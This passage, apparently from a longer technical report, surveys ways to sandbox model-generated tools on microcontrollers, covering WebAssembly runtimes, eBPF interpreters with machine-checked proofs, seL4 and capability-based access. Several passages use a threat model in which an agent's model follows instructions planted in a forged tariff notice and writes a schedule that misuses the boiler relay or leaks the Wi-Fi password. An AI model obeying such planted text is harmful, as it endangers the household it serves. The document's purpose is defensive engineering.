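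To reach the thermometer or relay, a module has to import a function from the host, and the device's developer decides which functions to supply. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (Seidler, Krause and Ulbrich, 2025) points out that imported functions are native code with no automatic bounds check, and leaves memory isolation there to the host. If the schedule passes the message function a position and a length, that function must check that the text lies inside the schedule's memory. Deciding what such functions should permit is a separate problem from how the sandbox works.

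Inside its own memory, a WebAssembly program has less protection than a native program on a PC. *WADE* (2026), which proposes a detector for abnormal behaviour in WebAssembly programs, explains that all of linear memory is always readable and writable. There are also no gaps between the stack and the heap that would make an overflow crash the program. A hostile tariff notice that overflows a buffer in the schedule could therefore change the schedule's stored target temperature, and the schedule would then call the relay function, which it is allowed to do.

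### Why microcontrollers cannot use guard pages

Servers mostly avoid the bounds check because a 64-bit processor with an MMU has an enormous range of virtual addresses. *Cage* (2024), a paper on hardware support for WebAssembly, describes how runtimes usually do this. The runtime reserves 4 GiB of virtual addresses for each program and marks everything beyond the program's real memory as inaccessible. A 32-bit position cannot point past 4 GiB, so a stray access hits one of these inaccessible guard pages and the MMU raises a fault, without slowing valid accesses. Adding the constant offset can produce an address past 4 GiB, so runtimes also reserve extra space or check large offsets. According to *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023), only the pages in use need physical memory.

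A microcontroller without an MMU has no virtual addresses to reserve. Its addresses are also only 32 bits long, so 4 GiB is its entire address range, including the flash, the peripherals and all other programs' data. Some Linux devices, such as routers with 32-bit processors, have an MMU but still lack the address space for a 4 GiB reservation.

Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, once depended on guard pages, so it could not run on such chips. Its developers have since added a setting that uses only explicit checks. The Bytecode Alliance, the nonprofit behind Wasmtime, reports that the runtime now needs nothing from the platform except a way to allocate memory.

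### Interpreting a tool or compiling it beforehand

The overhead of the checks depends heavily on how the device runs the bytecode. An interpreter reads, decodes and executes each instruction, with the bounds check as one more step in its own code. It spends most of its time reading and decoding. Ahead-of-time (AoT) compilation does that work once, usually off the device, and produces machine code with the checks built in. Compiling on the device just before running, as browsers do, takes too much memory and makes timing too unpredictable for a microcontroller.

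Seidler and colleagues collected measurements on microcontrollers from earlier papers and found that WebAssembly took 1.14 to 36.15 times as long as native code. Only AoT compilation reached the low end, and interpreters typically took more than ten times as long. *WebAssembly on Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (Has, Ben Abdesslem and Xiong, 2025) reports timings for two interpreters sorting 100 integers on small boards. On an ESP32-C6, native code took 578 microseconds and the wasm3 interpreter took 6,358, or 11 times as long. On a Raspberry Pi Pico, native code took 612 microseconds and the WAMR interpreter took 29,475, or 48 times as long, which is above the range Seidler and colleagues found. Native code used at most 0.1 millijoules of energy, while the interpreters used between 1.12 and 3.11.

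An interpreter still has practical advantages. The same bytecode runs on every chip that has the interpreter, whereas AoT code suits one type of processor. A device can also validate WebAssembly bytecode when it arrives. It can validate little in machine code, so it has to trust whoever compiled the code, and a compiler bug can silently leave out a check.

### eWASM: compiled code with software checks

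In 2020, Peach, Pan and colleagues presented *eWASM*, which they believed was the first compiled sandbox for microcontrollers. Confining programs by inserting checks was an old idea, but embedded developers had generally considered it too slow. ARMor, an earlier system for small chips, limited the slowdown by checking only writes, which would let a heating-schedule program read the Wi-Fi password.

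The researchers' compiler translates WebAssembly into machine code for Arm's Cortex-M processors, which are used in many household devices. The runtime is 1,200 lines of C. Each sandbox runs as a separate FreeRTOS thread, so a more urgent task can interrupt an endless loop, which a bounds check would not do. The researchers built and compared several versions of the memory check.

- Conditional checking applies the rule above at each access and traps when it fails. In their example listing, this adds about six instructions to a read that otherwise takes three.
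- Wrapping clears the upper bits of the position so that it always falls inside the block, and adds a single instruction. In a block of 65,536 bytes, an attempt to reach byte 65,540 reaches byte 4.
- A software page table looks up every access in a list of 1 KB pieces, which can be scattered around the chip's memory.

Wrapping breaks the WebAssembly standard, which requires a trap. The program continues with the wrong data, which causes confusing bugs, but the rest of the device stays safe. The listing wraps only the starting position, so the 4-byte read from the earlier example would still run two bytes past the end. A device that uses wrapping should therefore leave a few unused bytes there. Wrapping also requires a block whose size is a power of two, so a tool that needs 33 KiB gets 64 KiB.

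The table gives the average running time on a set of mostly mathematical test programs, as a multiple of native C.

| Memory check in eWASM | Cortex-M7, 216 MHz | Cortex-M4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no protection) | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Wrapping | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| Conditional | 1.68 | 1.52 |
| Software page table | 3.96 | 1.63 |

The first row shows that more than half of wrapping's overhead on the faster chip comes from other parts of the design, such as converting positions to real addresses. The M4 figures somewhat understate the checks' relative overhead because Peach and colleagues switched off that chip's hardware for decimal arithmetic. The processor spent much of its time emulating that hardware, so the checks took up a smaller share of the total running time.

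The comparison with an interpreter, wasm3, is probably the most useful result for a heating controller, because it includes a PID controller, the standard program for holding a temperature or speed at a target. The PID controller took 1.26 times as long in eWASM with wrapping as it did in native code, and 30 times as long in wasm3. A small neural network took 2.56 times as long in eWASM and 67 times as long in wasm3. In the cryptography test, wasm3 had not finished a single run after two hours.

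Compiled WebAssembly takes more flash than the C version, generally up to four times as much. C would leave lookup tables in flash, but WebAssembly has no read-only memory, so the runtime must copy them into RAM, which is much scarcer.

eWASM checks memory bounds without protection hardware, but it needs the MPU to guard the end of the execution stack, which a tool could otherwise overrun with deeply nested function calls. The researchers had hoped to use the MPU for the bounds check too, but gave up because compiled code constantly alternates between linear memory, which the tool may access, and the execution stack, which it may not. No single MPU setting works for both, and changing the setting at each switch would have taken longer than the check.

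### OmniWasm: letting the MPU do the checking

Four years later, *OmniWasm*, by Bai, Pan and Parmer, got around this with two obscure Arm instructions, `ldrt` and `strt`. A Cortex-M processor runs in either a privileged mode, meant for the operating system, or an unprivileged one, and the MPU can have different rules for each. The two instructions read and write memory under the unprivileged rules even when the processor is in privileged mode.

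OmniWasm runs the sandboxed tool in privileged mode. Its compiler translates the tool's reads and writes into `ldrt` and `strt`, which access memory with unprivileged permissions, and the MPU limits unprivileged access to the tool's linear memory. Accesses that the compiler adds itself, such as saving a return address, use ordinary instructions and can reach the execution stack. Neither kind of access needs a software check, and the MPU settings can stay the same while the tool runs.

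In the paper's example, a tool has 67 KiB of memory. On the chip used, the size of an MPU region must be a power of two, so the runtime covers this memory with three regions of 64, 2 and 1 KiB. A read 64 KiB from the start falls in the second region and succeeds. A read 128 KiB from the start is outside all three, so the hardware raises a fault. With wrapping, the same tool would have needed 128 KiB of memory.

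On a Cortex-M7, Bai and colleagues found OmniWasm about as fast as wrapping and faster than conditional checks. It was about 1.2 times slower than an idealised version with ordinary read and write instructions, mainly because `ldrt` and `strt` offer fewer ways to specify an address and so need extra instructions. For a chip with the right hardware, OmniWasm is a better choice than either of eWASM's fast options because it saves memory without losing speed.

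The design is slightly alarming, though, because a generated tool runs with the operating system's privileges and only the compiler's choice of instructions confines it. One ordinary write instruction in the wrong place would give the tool access to the whole chip. Bai and colleagues therefore include the compiler in the trusted computing base, along with the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

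Both systems link the compiled tool into the device's firmware before the firmware goes onto the chip. This would work for a third-party radiator-valve driver, which changes perhaps once a year. A schedule that a model writes after the device is installed would need either a new firmware image or an additional program to load machine code safely.

### treVM: loading bytecode over the network

*treVM* (Lavandier, Buil and colleagues, April 2026) uses interpreters for this kind of job. It runs small WebAssembly programs, called capsules, on Ariel OS, a microcontroller operating system written in Rust. The device can receive a capsule over an authenticated connection, then either run it once and discard it or keep it to handle requests from other machines. In both cases, the rest of the firmware is unchanged.

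To choose a runtime, the researchers tested five runtimes, two of them in two variants each, on four boards covering three processor types. They excluded wasm3 because nobody had maintained it since 2022, and machine code compiled ahead of time because it would tie each capsule to one type of chip. The table shows scores on CoreMark, a common processor test in which higher is better.

| Runtime | nRF52840 | RP2350 (Pico 2 W) | ESP32-C6 | ESP-WROOM-32 |
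|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime without SIMD | 5.1 | 18.6 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Wasmi | 4.8 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| WAMR, fast interpreter | 3.8 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Wasmtime | 3.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| WAMR | 1.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Wasm-interpreter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Wasefire | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Leaving out support for SIMD instructions, which process several values at once, made Wasmtime smaller and usually faster. The researchers call the speedup surprising and difficult to explain.

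No runtime was best on every measure. Wasmi was the fastest overall across a second, broader set of tests but used the most flash. WAMR used the least flash, but its peak RAM use was well above Wasmtime's on some tests, and its fast variant ran out of memory on one test on every board except the Pico 2. Lavandier and colleagues chose Wasmtime without SIMD as a compromise. It also suits their Rust system, supports a standard way to describe the functions a host offers to capsules, and lets a capsule have less than 64 KiB of memory.

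Wasmtime is fast here because another machine first optimises the WebAssembly code and translates it into Pulley, a simpler bytecode that the interpreter on the device can run in fewer steps. Pulley bytecode is still portable, but the device relies on the translator to send it only valid code. To stop endless loops, treVM can use Wasmtime's "fuel", a cap on the number of instructions a capsule may execute.

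The researchers measured the full system on the nRF52840, which has the same 256 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash as the heating controller. The operating system with a minimal secure network server took 208 KB of flash and 29 KB of RAM. Adding treVM and a capsule that only computes Fibonacci numbers raised these to 560 KB and 60 KB. With a capsule that stays on the device and reads a sensor, which is fairly close to what a heating schedule does, the system took 626 KB of flash and 130 KB of RAM. They estimate that the capsule and its memory take about 80 KB of that RAM, so the controller could fit two such capsules but not three.

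### The memory budget

Each capsule in treVM has 32 KiB of linear memory, half the minimum in standard WebAssembly. The standard 64 KiB pages can take up most of a small device's memory. Suppose the controller keeps three tools loaded: the heating schedule, a valve driver and a small program that summarises energy use. Each needs at least one page, so together they take 192 KiB of the 256 KiB on the chip, even if each tool uses only 5 KiB. That leaves 64 KiB for the WebAssembly runtime, the operating system, the network stack and any part of the agent runtime that runs on the device.

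Memory use can rise further when a tool requests more memory. Barragan Torres, a developer who ran Wasmtime on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 to read a sensor and drive a display, described this problem in a forum discussion last updated in March 2026. His compiled program requested a second page as soon as it needed any memory for changing data. A computer with an MMU can attach another page to the end of the existing block, but on the Pico the host had to find a new continuous block of two pages and copy the old page into it before releasing the original. The program therefore briefly occupied three pages. On the heating controller, a single tool would briefly need 192 KiB.

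A proposed addition to the standard, custom page sizes, lets each module set its own page size. With pages of one byte, a tool can have exactly as much memory as it needs. Lavandier and colleagues think that 16 KiB or even less would be enough for their simple capsules. At 16 KiB each, the three tools take 48 KiB instead of 192, freeing 144 KiB. Smaller pages also let the host grow a tool's memory by a kilobyte or two instead of another 64 KiB, although it still has to copy the block if there is no free space after it.

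The proposal has reached the third phase of the standards process, in which developers build and test implementations. Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals* lists it in the second tier of support. The tools that produce modules must also support it, since a program compiled for 64 KiB pages will still use them. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Support for the custom-page-sizes WebAssembly proposal*, submitted the missing option for the standard linker, the tool that assembles the final module. Barragan Torres tried a page size of one byte, but the setting seemed to have no effect on his program. Bai and colleagues modified their own compiler tools to get 1 KB pages. It is therefore worth checking the page size in the finished module before relying on the feature.

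The tools fit in memory more easily if they don't all have to be loaded at once. A program that summarises a month's energy use can run, report its result and free its block of memory before the next tool starts. The schedule can also be unloaded between runs if it saves its settings elsewhere, although reloading it takes time.

### When the slowdown matters

All of these measurements come from ordinary embedded programs rather than agents, but they allow a rough estimate of the delay an agent would see. Across the range that Seidler and colleagues collected, a heating decision that takes 1 millisecond in native code would take between 1.14 and 36 milliseconds in WebAssembly. If the agent has just waited two seconds for a remote model to answer, even the slower figure adds less than 2% to the wait, which is too little for anyone in the house to notice.

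Ou and Yang (2026), in *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things*, found that reading a sensor through WebAssembly on nRF52840 boards took 6% longer than reading it natively, mostly because of the runtime's startup time. For messages sent over the network, the added delay was below 1%, because the network took up nearly all the time. These slowdowns are far smaller than those for sorting because the tool does little computing itself and mainly calls a host function, which runs at native speed.

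The same reasoning applies to energy if the tool runs rarely. At 3.11 millijoules per run, the highest figure Has and colleagues measured, a tool that runs once a minute uses about 4.5 joules a day. An ordinary AA battery holds roughly 10,000 joules. Energy use matters much more for a battery-powered sensor that processes a thousand samples a second.

Speed matters much more when a tool is part of a fast control loop. Suppose a motor needs a correction every millisecond, and the PID calculation takes 50 microseconds in native code. eWASM's slowdown of 1.26 raises that to 63 microseconds, which leaves plenty of time, but wasm3's slowdown of 30 raises it to 1.5 milliseconds, which misses the deadline. Interpreters are at least consistent, and in nearly all of treVM's timing tests the results varied by less than 0.1%. A developer can therefore measure a tool once and know fairly reliably whether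 it will meet its deadline, as long as the test covers the longest path through the code.

Many industrial processes are slow enough for an interpreter most of the time. Seidler and colleagues describe a margarine factory where operations take hundreds of milliseconds to minutes, but a leak of hot fluid or hydrogen needs a prompt response. Similarly, an interpreted schedule can decide when a boiler heats the house, but the cut-out that turns off the burner when the water gets too hot belongs in native firmware, at a higher priority than any tool.

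## Can a sandbox for a microcontroller be proved correct?

A software sandbox works only if the program that enforces it is correct. One wrong comparison in a WebAssembly runtime's bounds check could let a heating schedule write to the relay's address, and on a chip without memory protection nothing else would stop it. Tests can find such mistakes but cannot rule them out, because nobody can run every program that a model might write. A proof can cover all of those programs, but writing one takes enormous effort, so the researchers who have done it for microcontrollers chose a much smaller sandbox than WebAssembly.

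### eBPF on a microcontroller

Linux uses eBPF, a small bytecode, to run short programs inside its kernel, for example to filter network traffic. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that eBPF instructions closely resemble those of real processors, so a compiler can translate most of them one for one. *Minimal Virtual Machines on IoT Microcontrollers* (2020) introduced rBPF, which runs eBPF programs on very small devices. In *Femto-Containers* (2022), Zandberg, Baccelli and colleagues extended rBPF into a system that loads several programs over the network and keeps them isolated from each other. The system runs on RIOT, an open-source operating system for microcontrollers.

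An rBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers, a 512-byte stack and no heap. Every instruction takes up 64 bits: 8 for the operation, 4 for each of two registers, 16 for an offset and 32 for a constant. Before a program runs for the first time, a checker reads through it and rejects it if it breaks any of these rules:

- Each register number must be between 0 and 10. The 4-bit field has room for numbers up to 15, but those registers don't exist.
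- No instruction may overwrite register 10, which holds the address of the stack.
- Every jump must land inside the program. Programs cannot compute a jump's destination as they run, so the checker knows all the destinations in advance.

The system also limits a program's length and the number of branches it may take. A program of 100 instructions with a limit of 1,000 branches can execute at most 100,000 instructions, so an endless loop eventually stops.

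The checker cannot verify memory accesses in advance, because a program may compute an address as it runs. Unlike a WebAssembly tool, an rBPF program uses the chip's real addresses, and the interpreter checks each one against a list of permitted regions. The heating schedule might have three: its stack, a read-only record of the time and temperature, and a few writable bytes for its decision. The relay's register is outside these regions, so the interpreter aborts the schedule if it tries to write there. The firmware can also share an existing buffer without copying it. In Zandberg and colleagues' example, a firewall program can read a network packet but not change it.

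Programs start only from hooks, which are points in the firmware where the device's developer has allowed a program to run, such as when a timer fires or a packet arrives. An empty hook takes about 100 clock cycles, or less than 2 microseconds at 64 MHz, so a developer can include many of them with little delay. Adding a hook later requires a firmware update.

### Memory and speed compared with WebAssembly and MicroPython

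Zandberg and colleagues compared four runtimes on an nRF52840 board, whose chip has the same amount of memory as the heating controller. Each runtime computed a checksum over 360 bytes of text.

| Runtime | Flash | RAM | Start-up time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native C | – | – | – | 27 µs |
| rBPF | 4.4 KiB | 0.6 KiB | 1 µs | 2,133 µs |
| wasm3 (WebAssembly) | 64 KiB | 85 KiB | 17,096 µs | 980 µs |
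| RIOTjs (JavaScript) | 121 KiB | 18 KiB | 5,589 µs | 14,726 µs |
| MicroPython | 101 KiB | 8.2 KiB | 21,907 µs | 16,325 µs |

RIOT took 52.5 KiB of flash, so rBPF increased the total by about 8% and MicroPython nearly tripled it. The standard 64 KiB page took up most of wasm3's RAM. Smaller pages would reduce its RAM use, but the remaining 21 KiB is still 35 times what rBPF used.

wasm3 runs programs about twice as fast as rBPF but takes 17 milliseconds to load one, so rBPF finishes first if the device loads a tool, runs it once and discards it. On these figures, wasm3 catches up at the fifteenth run, which a heating schedule that runs every minute would reach in a quarter of an hour.

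The difference in memory matters more. Each additional rBPF program needs 624 bytes of RAM plus its own code, and Zandberg and colleagues estimate that a chip with 256 KiB could hold about 100 programs of 2,000 bytes each. On a similar chip, treVM had room for two WebAssembly capsules that read sensors, partly because each capsule gets far more working memory than the 512-byte stack of an rBPF program. None of these tests involved an agent, but an interpreter runs a program the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it.

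### What eBPF makes hard for a generated tool

The small stack is the first limit a model would run into. A week of hourly target temperatures fits, taking 336 bytes at two bytes each, but targets every 15 minutes would take 1,344 bytes, so the firmware would have to supply that table as an extra memory region. eBPF also has no instructions for decimal arithmetic, so the schedule has to store 19.5 °C as 195 tenths of a degree.

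Constant data, such as text and lookup tables, causes a less obvious problem. A compiler normally stores it separately from the instructions and leaves blanks for a loader to fill in with its addresses. Kubica points out in *Using eBPF for Microcontroller Compartmentalization* that existing eBPF interpreters for microcontrollers cannot do this data relocation, which limits the programs they can run. A schedule that sends "Heating starts at 17:30" may therefore have nowhere to store that text. The firmware could store a few fixed messages and let the schedule choose one by number, which is also safer than letting it send arbitrary text.

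rBPF also limits control flow. A WebAssembly schedule can choose a weekday or weekend function through a table, but an rBPF schedule has to use ordinary branches. An rBPF program cannot wait for an event either. The firmware starts it, it runs to its end, and any data it needs for the next run has to go into a small store of numbered values that RIOT keeps for it.

A model would therefore have to write restricted C or Rust instead of the Python that some agent designs above use. A compiler on the server can catch many mistakes, including a stack that is too large, and the agent runtime can send the errors back to the model. This should work reasonably well for a schedule or an alarm threshold, but eBPF is a poor choice for a program that parses web pages or handles long text.

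### How the CertrBPF proof works

CertrBPF is a version of the rBPF interpreter and checker with a proof of correctness. Its developers, mostly at the French research institute Inria, wrote the proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The developers worked in five stages.

1. They described the interpreter as a mathematical function. It takes the state of the virtual machine (the program, the current position, the registers, the memory and the list of regions) and returns the state after one more instruction. If an instruction would do something that C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero, the function returns a special crash value.
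2. They included checks before every risky operation. A division needs a divisor other than zero. A memory access must be aligned, must lie entirely within one region and must have that region's permission.
3. They proved that the crash value never occurs. To do so, they defined a well-formed state, in which the registers hold ordinary 64-bit numbers, the regions exist and do not overlap, and the program has passed the checker. They then showed that an instruction executed in a well-formed state never crashes and always leaves another well-formed state, which covers runs of any length.
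4. They rewrote the function in a style closer to C and proved that the two versions always give the same result.
5. They used a tool called ∂x to turn the second version into C code. They did not assume that the tool was correct. Instead, they loaded the C code back into Coq and proved that it behaves as the function does.

Without the fifth stage, the proof would apply only to a description of the interpreter, and a bug in the C code could still let a program escape the sandbox.

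Suppose the schedule's temperature record is a read-only region of 16 bytes. A 4-byte read from position 12 passes the check because it stops exactly at the region's end. A read from position 16 fails, and so does any write. The check must also handle addresses that wrap round to zero, the problem described earlier for WebAssembly's bounds check. A programmer can easily forget that case, but Coq would not accept a proof that left it out.

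The theorem is that, for every program that passes the checker, the interpreter's C code reads and writes only within the regions the program has permission to use and never performs an operation whose result C leaves undefined. If a program breaks a rule while running, it stops with an error and the rest of the device keeps working.

The theorem holds regardless of who wrote the program or why, so it covers a schedule that a model writes next year, even if the model is following instructions in a forged tariff notice to attack the house. This makes the approach attractive for generated tools, because the developers prove the interpreter correct once and don't have to prove anything about individual tools.

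### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof covers only the C source code, which must still be compiled to machine code. CompCert, a C compiler with its own Coq proof, could do this for Arm and RISC-V chips. However, CertrBPF's developers compiled the versions they measured with GCC, which has no such proof. They chose settings that make GCC treat arithmetic overflow and pointers as CompCert does. They also had GCC turn certain recursive calls into loops, because the proof assumes that the interpreter's stack never overflows. Even with these precautions, a bug in GCC could remove a check. CompCert does not support the Xtensa processors in many ESP32 chips, so users of those chips need another compiler.

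Host functions are a bigger gap for an agent. An rBPF program calls these firmware functions by number, and the proof treats them as trusted. If the message function copies text from whatever address the schedule supplies, the schedule can pass it the address of the Wi-Fi password. The function then sends out the password, even though the interpreter still satisfies the theorem. A developer creates a similar hole by adding the relay's register to the list of permitted regions.

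The theorem also covers only what the interpreter does to the rest of the device. RIOT's drivers and network code share the same memory, and an overflow in the radio driver could overwrite the region list while the interpreter is using it. Zandberg and colleagues measured the verified interpreter at 1,378 bytes of flash, less than 3% of the size of the operating system around it, and most of the code on a device like the heating controller still has no proof. To cover more of the device, *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) presents a pipeline for formally verified microcontroller firmware.

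The hardware also has to behave as its manual describes, and people have to define the virtual machine correctly. If the definition in stage one gave a region the wrong boundary, each later stage would preserve the error.

### What the verified version costs

CertrBPF has roughly 36,000 lines of Coq definitions and proofs for about 500 lines of C that run on the device. A change to the C code can mean redoing part of the proof.

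Verification adds little to the memory needed on the device. On a Cortex-M4, the verified interpreter in Femto-Containers needed 48 bytes more RAM than the ordinary one but less than half as much flash, 1,378 bytes against 2,992. Yuan, Lion and colleagues, in *Making an eBPF Virtual Machine Faster on Microcontrollers*, also found the verified interpreter smaller, at 1,502 bytes against 2,018 for the original rBPF. Part of the size difference arises because the verified interpreter in these comparisons lacked some of the original's code for calling the operating system, which a heating schedule would need to reach the relay.

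The speed results conflict. Zandberg and colleagues found the verified interpreter slower than the others on individual instructions. In earlier tests by CertrBPF's developers, it was noticeably slower than the original interpreter at branches on the Cortex-M but faster at averaging sensor readings on all three boards. Compiler settings and the mix of instructions probably explain much of the difference. Verification does not seem to slow the interpreter much. Interpreting bytecode instead of running native code has a far larger effect, and made the checksum 79 times slower.

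Yuan and colleagues also showed how to speed up a verified program without losing the proof. The original memory check searches the region list at every access. Their version stores the region each instruction last used and checks that one first. They proved that the new interpreter gives the same results as the old one if the regions do not overlap. The change took 612 bytes of flash. It made copying 60 elements faster, but copying a single element became slower because the program ended before it could benefit from the stored regions.

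### Verified compilation for rBPF

Linux avoids the slowness of an interpreter by using a just-in-time (JIT) compiler to translate eBPF into machine code on the device. Before compilation, the eBPF verifier analyses the program and rejects it if it might be unsafe, so the machine code needs few checks as it runs.

Microcontrollers cannot simply copy this arrangement. *Enabling eBPF on Embedded Systems Through Decoupled Verification* (2023) found the analysis too demanding for small embedded systems. It proposes having another machine analyse, compile and sign each program, so the device has to trust that machine. The Linux verifier has not itself been proved correct, and FOSDEM's *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier* cites several studies in which it accepted programs it should have rejected. Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues built Jitterbug, a framework for proving eBPF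 compilers correct, and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five compilers that were already in use.

Kubica reports native performance from µBPF, a JIT compiler that runs on Arm microcontrollers. But a JIT compiler writes machine code into memory and then runs it, so one wrong instruction can give a generated tool control of the whole chip.

In 2024, several of CertrBPF's developers published a verified JIT compiler for rBPF, with a proof that again runs from the specification to the C code. The compiler turns stretches of arithmetic into Arm machine code, while the interpreter still handles memory accesses and so keeps the proved check in place. On boards running RIOT, this was considerably faster than the earlier interpreters. Tools that mostly compute gain more than tools that mostly move data. The proof also needs a formal model of the Arm instructions the compiler produces, so supporting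 another type of chip requires a new model and new proofs. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents another JIT engine verified down to the machine code, so the technique is not limited to rBPF.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed another approach, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the receiving machine checks the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. *Keel* (2026) applies the idea to BPF programs with a proof checker that is itself verified and runs inside the kernel. If something similar fitted on the heating controller, the server could compile each schedule and attach a proof, and the controller would not have to trust the server. Nobody seems to have shown that it would fit in 256 KB of RAM.

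### Verified WebAssembly

WebAssembly's designers defined the language mathematically from the start, which makes it unusually suitable for proofs. In 2018, Conrad Watt translated the definition into the proof assistant Isabelle and found mistakes in the official rules. He and others later produced versions for both Isabelle and Coq. The main theorem is that a validated module never reaches a state for which the language defines no next step. This theorem covers only the language, so wasm3 or any other runtime could still have a faulty bounds check.

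This work can still help small devices indirectly. Researchers derived a verified interpreter from the Isabelle definition, and Wasmtime's developers run the same random programs on the interpreter and on Wasmtime to look for differences. This testing happens on the developers' computers, so a microcontroller that runs Wasmtime may benefit from the bug fixes without needing memory for the interpreter.

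vWasm, from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to what the heating controller needs. It is a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces stays inside its sandbox, whatever program goes in. Its size would not matter, because it could run on a server. But it produces code for the 64-bit x86 processors in PCs and servers, and somebody would have to write new proofs for the processors in microcontrollers. The same team's rWasm translates WebAssembly into the safe part of the programming language Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to enforce memory safety. Rust compilers support many microcontrollers, so rWasm could plausibly work on one, but the Rust compiler has no proof.

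VeriWasm checks the compiler's output instead. It confirms that the memory accesses and jumps in a finished x86 program stay within bounds, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. It was designed for server programs that rely on guard pages, which the heating controller's chip cannot provide. But the idea would suit OmniWasm well, because a checker could look for any ordinary write instruction that the compiler had misplaced. No such checker seems to exist yet.

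That leaves CertrBPF as the most practical choice for a microcontroller whose maker wants a proof about the sandbox's actual code. Zandberg and colleagues argue that WebAssembly runtimes are too large for this kind of verification. They count 10,000 lines of code in wasm3, against 1,500 in the original rBPF. This is good evidence that verifying a WebAssembly runtime would take more work, but it does not show that it is impossible, because other researchers have verified an operating system kernel about the size of wasm3.

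### seL4: a proof that relies on hardware

In 2009, researchers in Australia used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces the access rights between programs and, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C.

seL4 isolates programs in a very different way from CertrBPF. A program on seL4 runs as native machine code at full speed, and the MMU checks its memory accesses. The kernel has to set up the MMU's tables correctly, and the proof covers that work. The proof assumes that the MMU itself functions properly, and the original version also took the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language on trust.

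seL4 can confine much more of the device than CertrBPF can. The device's drivers and network code can run as separate programs, so an overflow in the radio driver stays within that driver's memory. With CertrBPF, the same overflow could destroy the sandbox. But seL4 needs an MMU, so it suits the larger boards and not the heating controller.

In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues bring this kind of proof to microcontrollers with an MPU. They set out to verify how Tock, an operating system already in production use, isolates its applications. Tock combines the MPU with a kernel written in Rust, and looked like one of the safer designs available. But the verification uncovered several subtle bugs, many of which let a malicious application take over the whole operating system. TickTock, their modified version of Tock, rules out such bugs by construction. The bugs may be the best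 argument for attempting a proof at all, because careful programmers had built Tock specifically to isolate applications and still missed them.

### Four meanings of "verified"

A buyer who reads that a heating controller has a "verified" sandbox should ask what was verified, because the word can mean very different things.

A sandbox described as "proved correct" may have only a formal specification, a precise mathematical description of what it should do. That specification can be wrong. Researchers who formalised all 153 sequential instructions of Linux's eBPF found errors in their first version when they ran it against the official tests. Even if the specification is correct, the controller's software may not follow it.

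A proof about code, like CertrBPF's, shows that a particular version of a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. If the manufacturer adds a faster memory check without updating the proof, the proof no longer covers the code running on the controller.

The word may also refer to attestation, a statement signed by the hardware or its firmware that identifies the running software. Attestation could show the energy supplier that a controller is running CertrBPF. It would work equally well for an interpreter with many security flaws, because it doesn't check whether the software it identifies is correct.

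"Verified" usually means that the device checked a digital signature, as Femto-Containers does for every program it receives over the network. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the program and that nobody has changed it since. This blocks programs from anyone without the key, but it is weak protection against an agent's own mistakes. If the agent runtime automatically signs whatever schedule the model writes, the signature will be valid even when the model followed instructions in a forged tariff notice.

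## How is a tool kept from misusing the devices and networks it may reach?

A tool can misuse a device without breaking out of its sandbox. For example, a heating schedule could turn the boiler on at three in the morning in July by calling the relay function, which the firmware supplies for switching the boiler, with the argument "on". WebAssembly's bounds checks and CertrBPF's theorem would both still hold, because every address the schedule uses lies inside its own memory, but they would not prevent the call.

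A tool can still pass harmful arguments in a permitted call, and stopping this takes further checks, either in the host functions or in a layer between them and the tool.

### A tool that starts with no rights

One approach is to start a tool with no rights and grant each one separately. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it, and that a program cannot forge. WebAssembly's imports are close to capabilities, because a schedule that receives no relay function cannot reach the relay. PicoClaw's built-in tools, in contrast, run with all the rights of the program they belong to.

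How much this restricts a tool depends on what each function can do. A function `set_pin(number, level)` lets the schedule control every pin on the chip, while `set_boiler(on)` lets it control only one relay.

The WebAssembly Component Model is a proposed standard for declaring such functions. The developer lists the functions and their input and output types in an interface file, and a tool can use only the interfaces that the runtime connects it to. treVM uses this model for its capsules, which have no access to the operating system by default. Lavandier and colleagues have so far added interfaces for random numbers, timers, logging and sensors. In their example, a capsule triggers a measurement on every sensor and then requests a filter that keeps only the temperature readings. Because the capsule chooses the filter, a hostile capsule with the same interface could presumably request the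 motion sensor's readings too. An interface that offered only the living-room temperature would be safer. Declaring types adds only a little protection here, because target temperatures of 22 °C and 72 °C are both valid numbers.

A less obvious problem is that a function that accepts a name can let its caller change things the caller has no right to change. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose the file for its debugging output. One of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had the right to change that file, though the user did not, and it had no way to separate its own rights from the user's. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

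A heating controller could have the same flaw if its firmware offered schedules a host function `save_log(name, text)`. The firmware can write to all of the chip's storage, so a schedule could pass the name of the Wi-Fi settings file and make the firmware overwrite it. With capabilities, the schedule would instead pass a reference to a log it had already been given, and it would have no reference to the Wi-Fi settings. The function must write through the log reference, because looking up the file again under the firmware's own rights would bring the problem back.

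### How TinyContainer grants and checks access

TinyContainer, the June 2026 system whose timer stopped the endless program in the test described earlier, brings this kind of access control to a microcontroller that runs programs from several parties. Buil and colleagues use "endpoint" for anything outside a program that the program may use, whether a peripheral, a remote service or a service in the firmware. Programs use endpoints much as Unix programs use files.

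1. The schedule calls `open()` with the number of the thermometer's endpoint.
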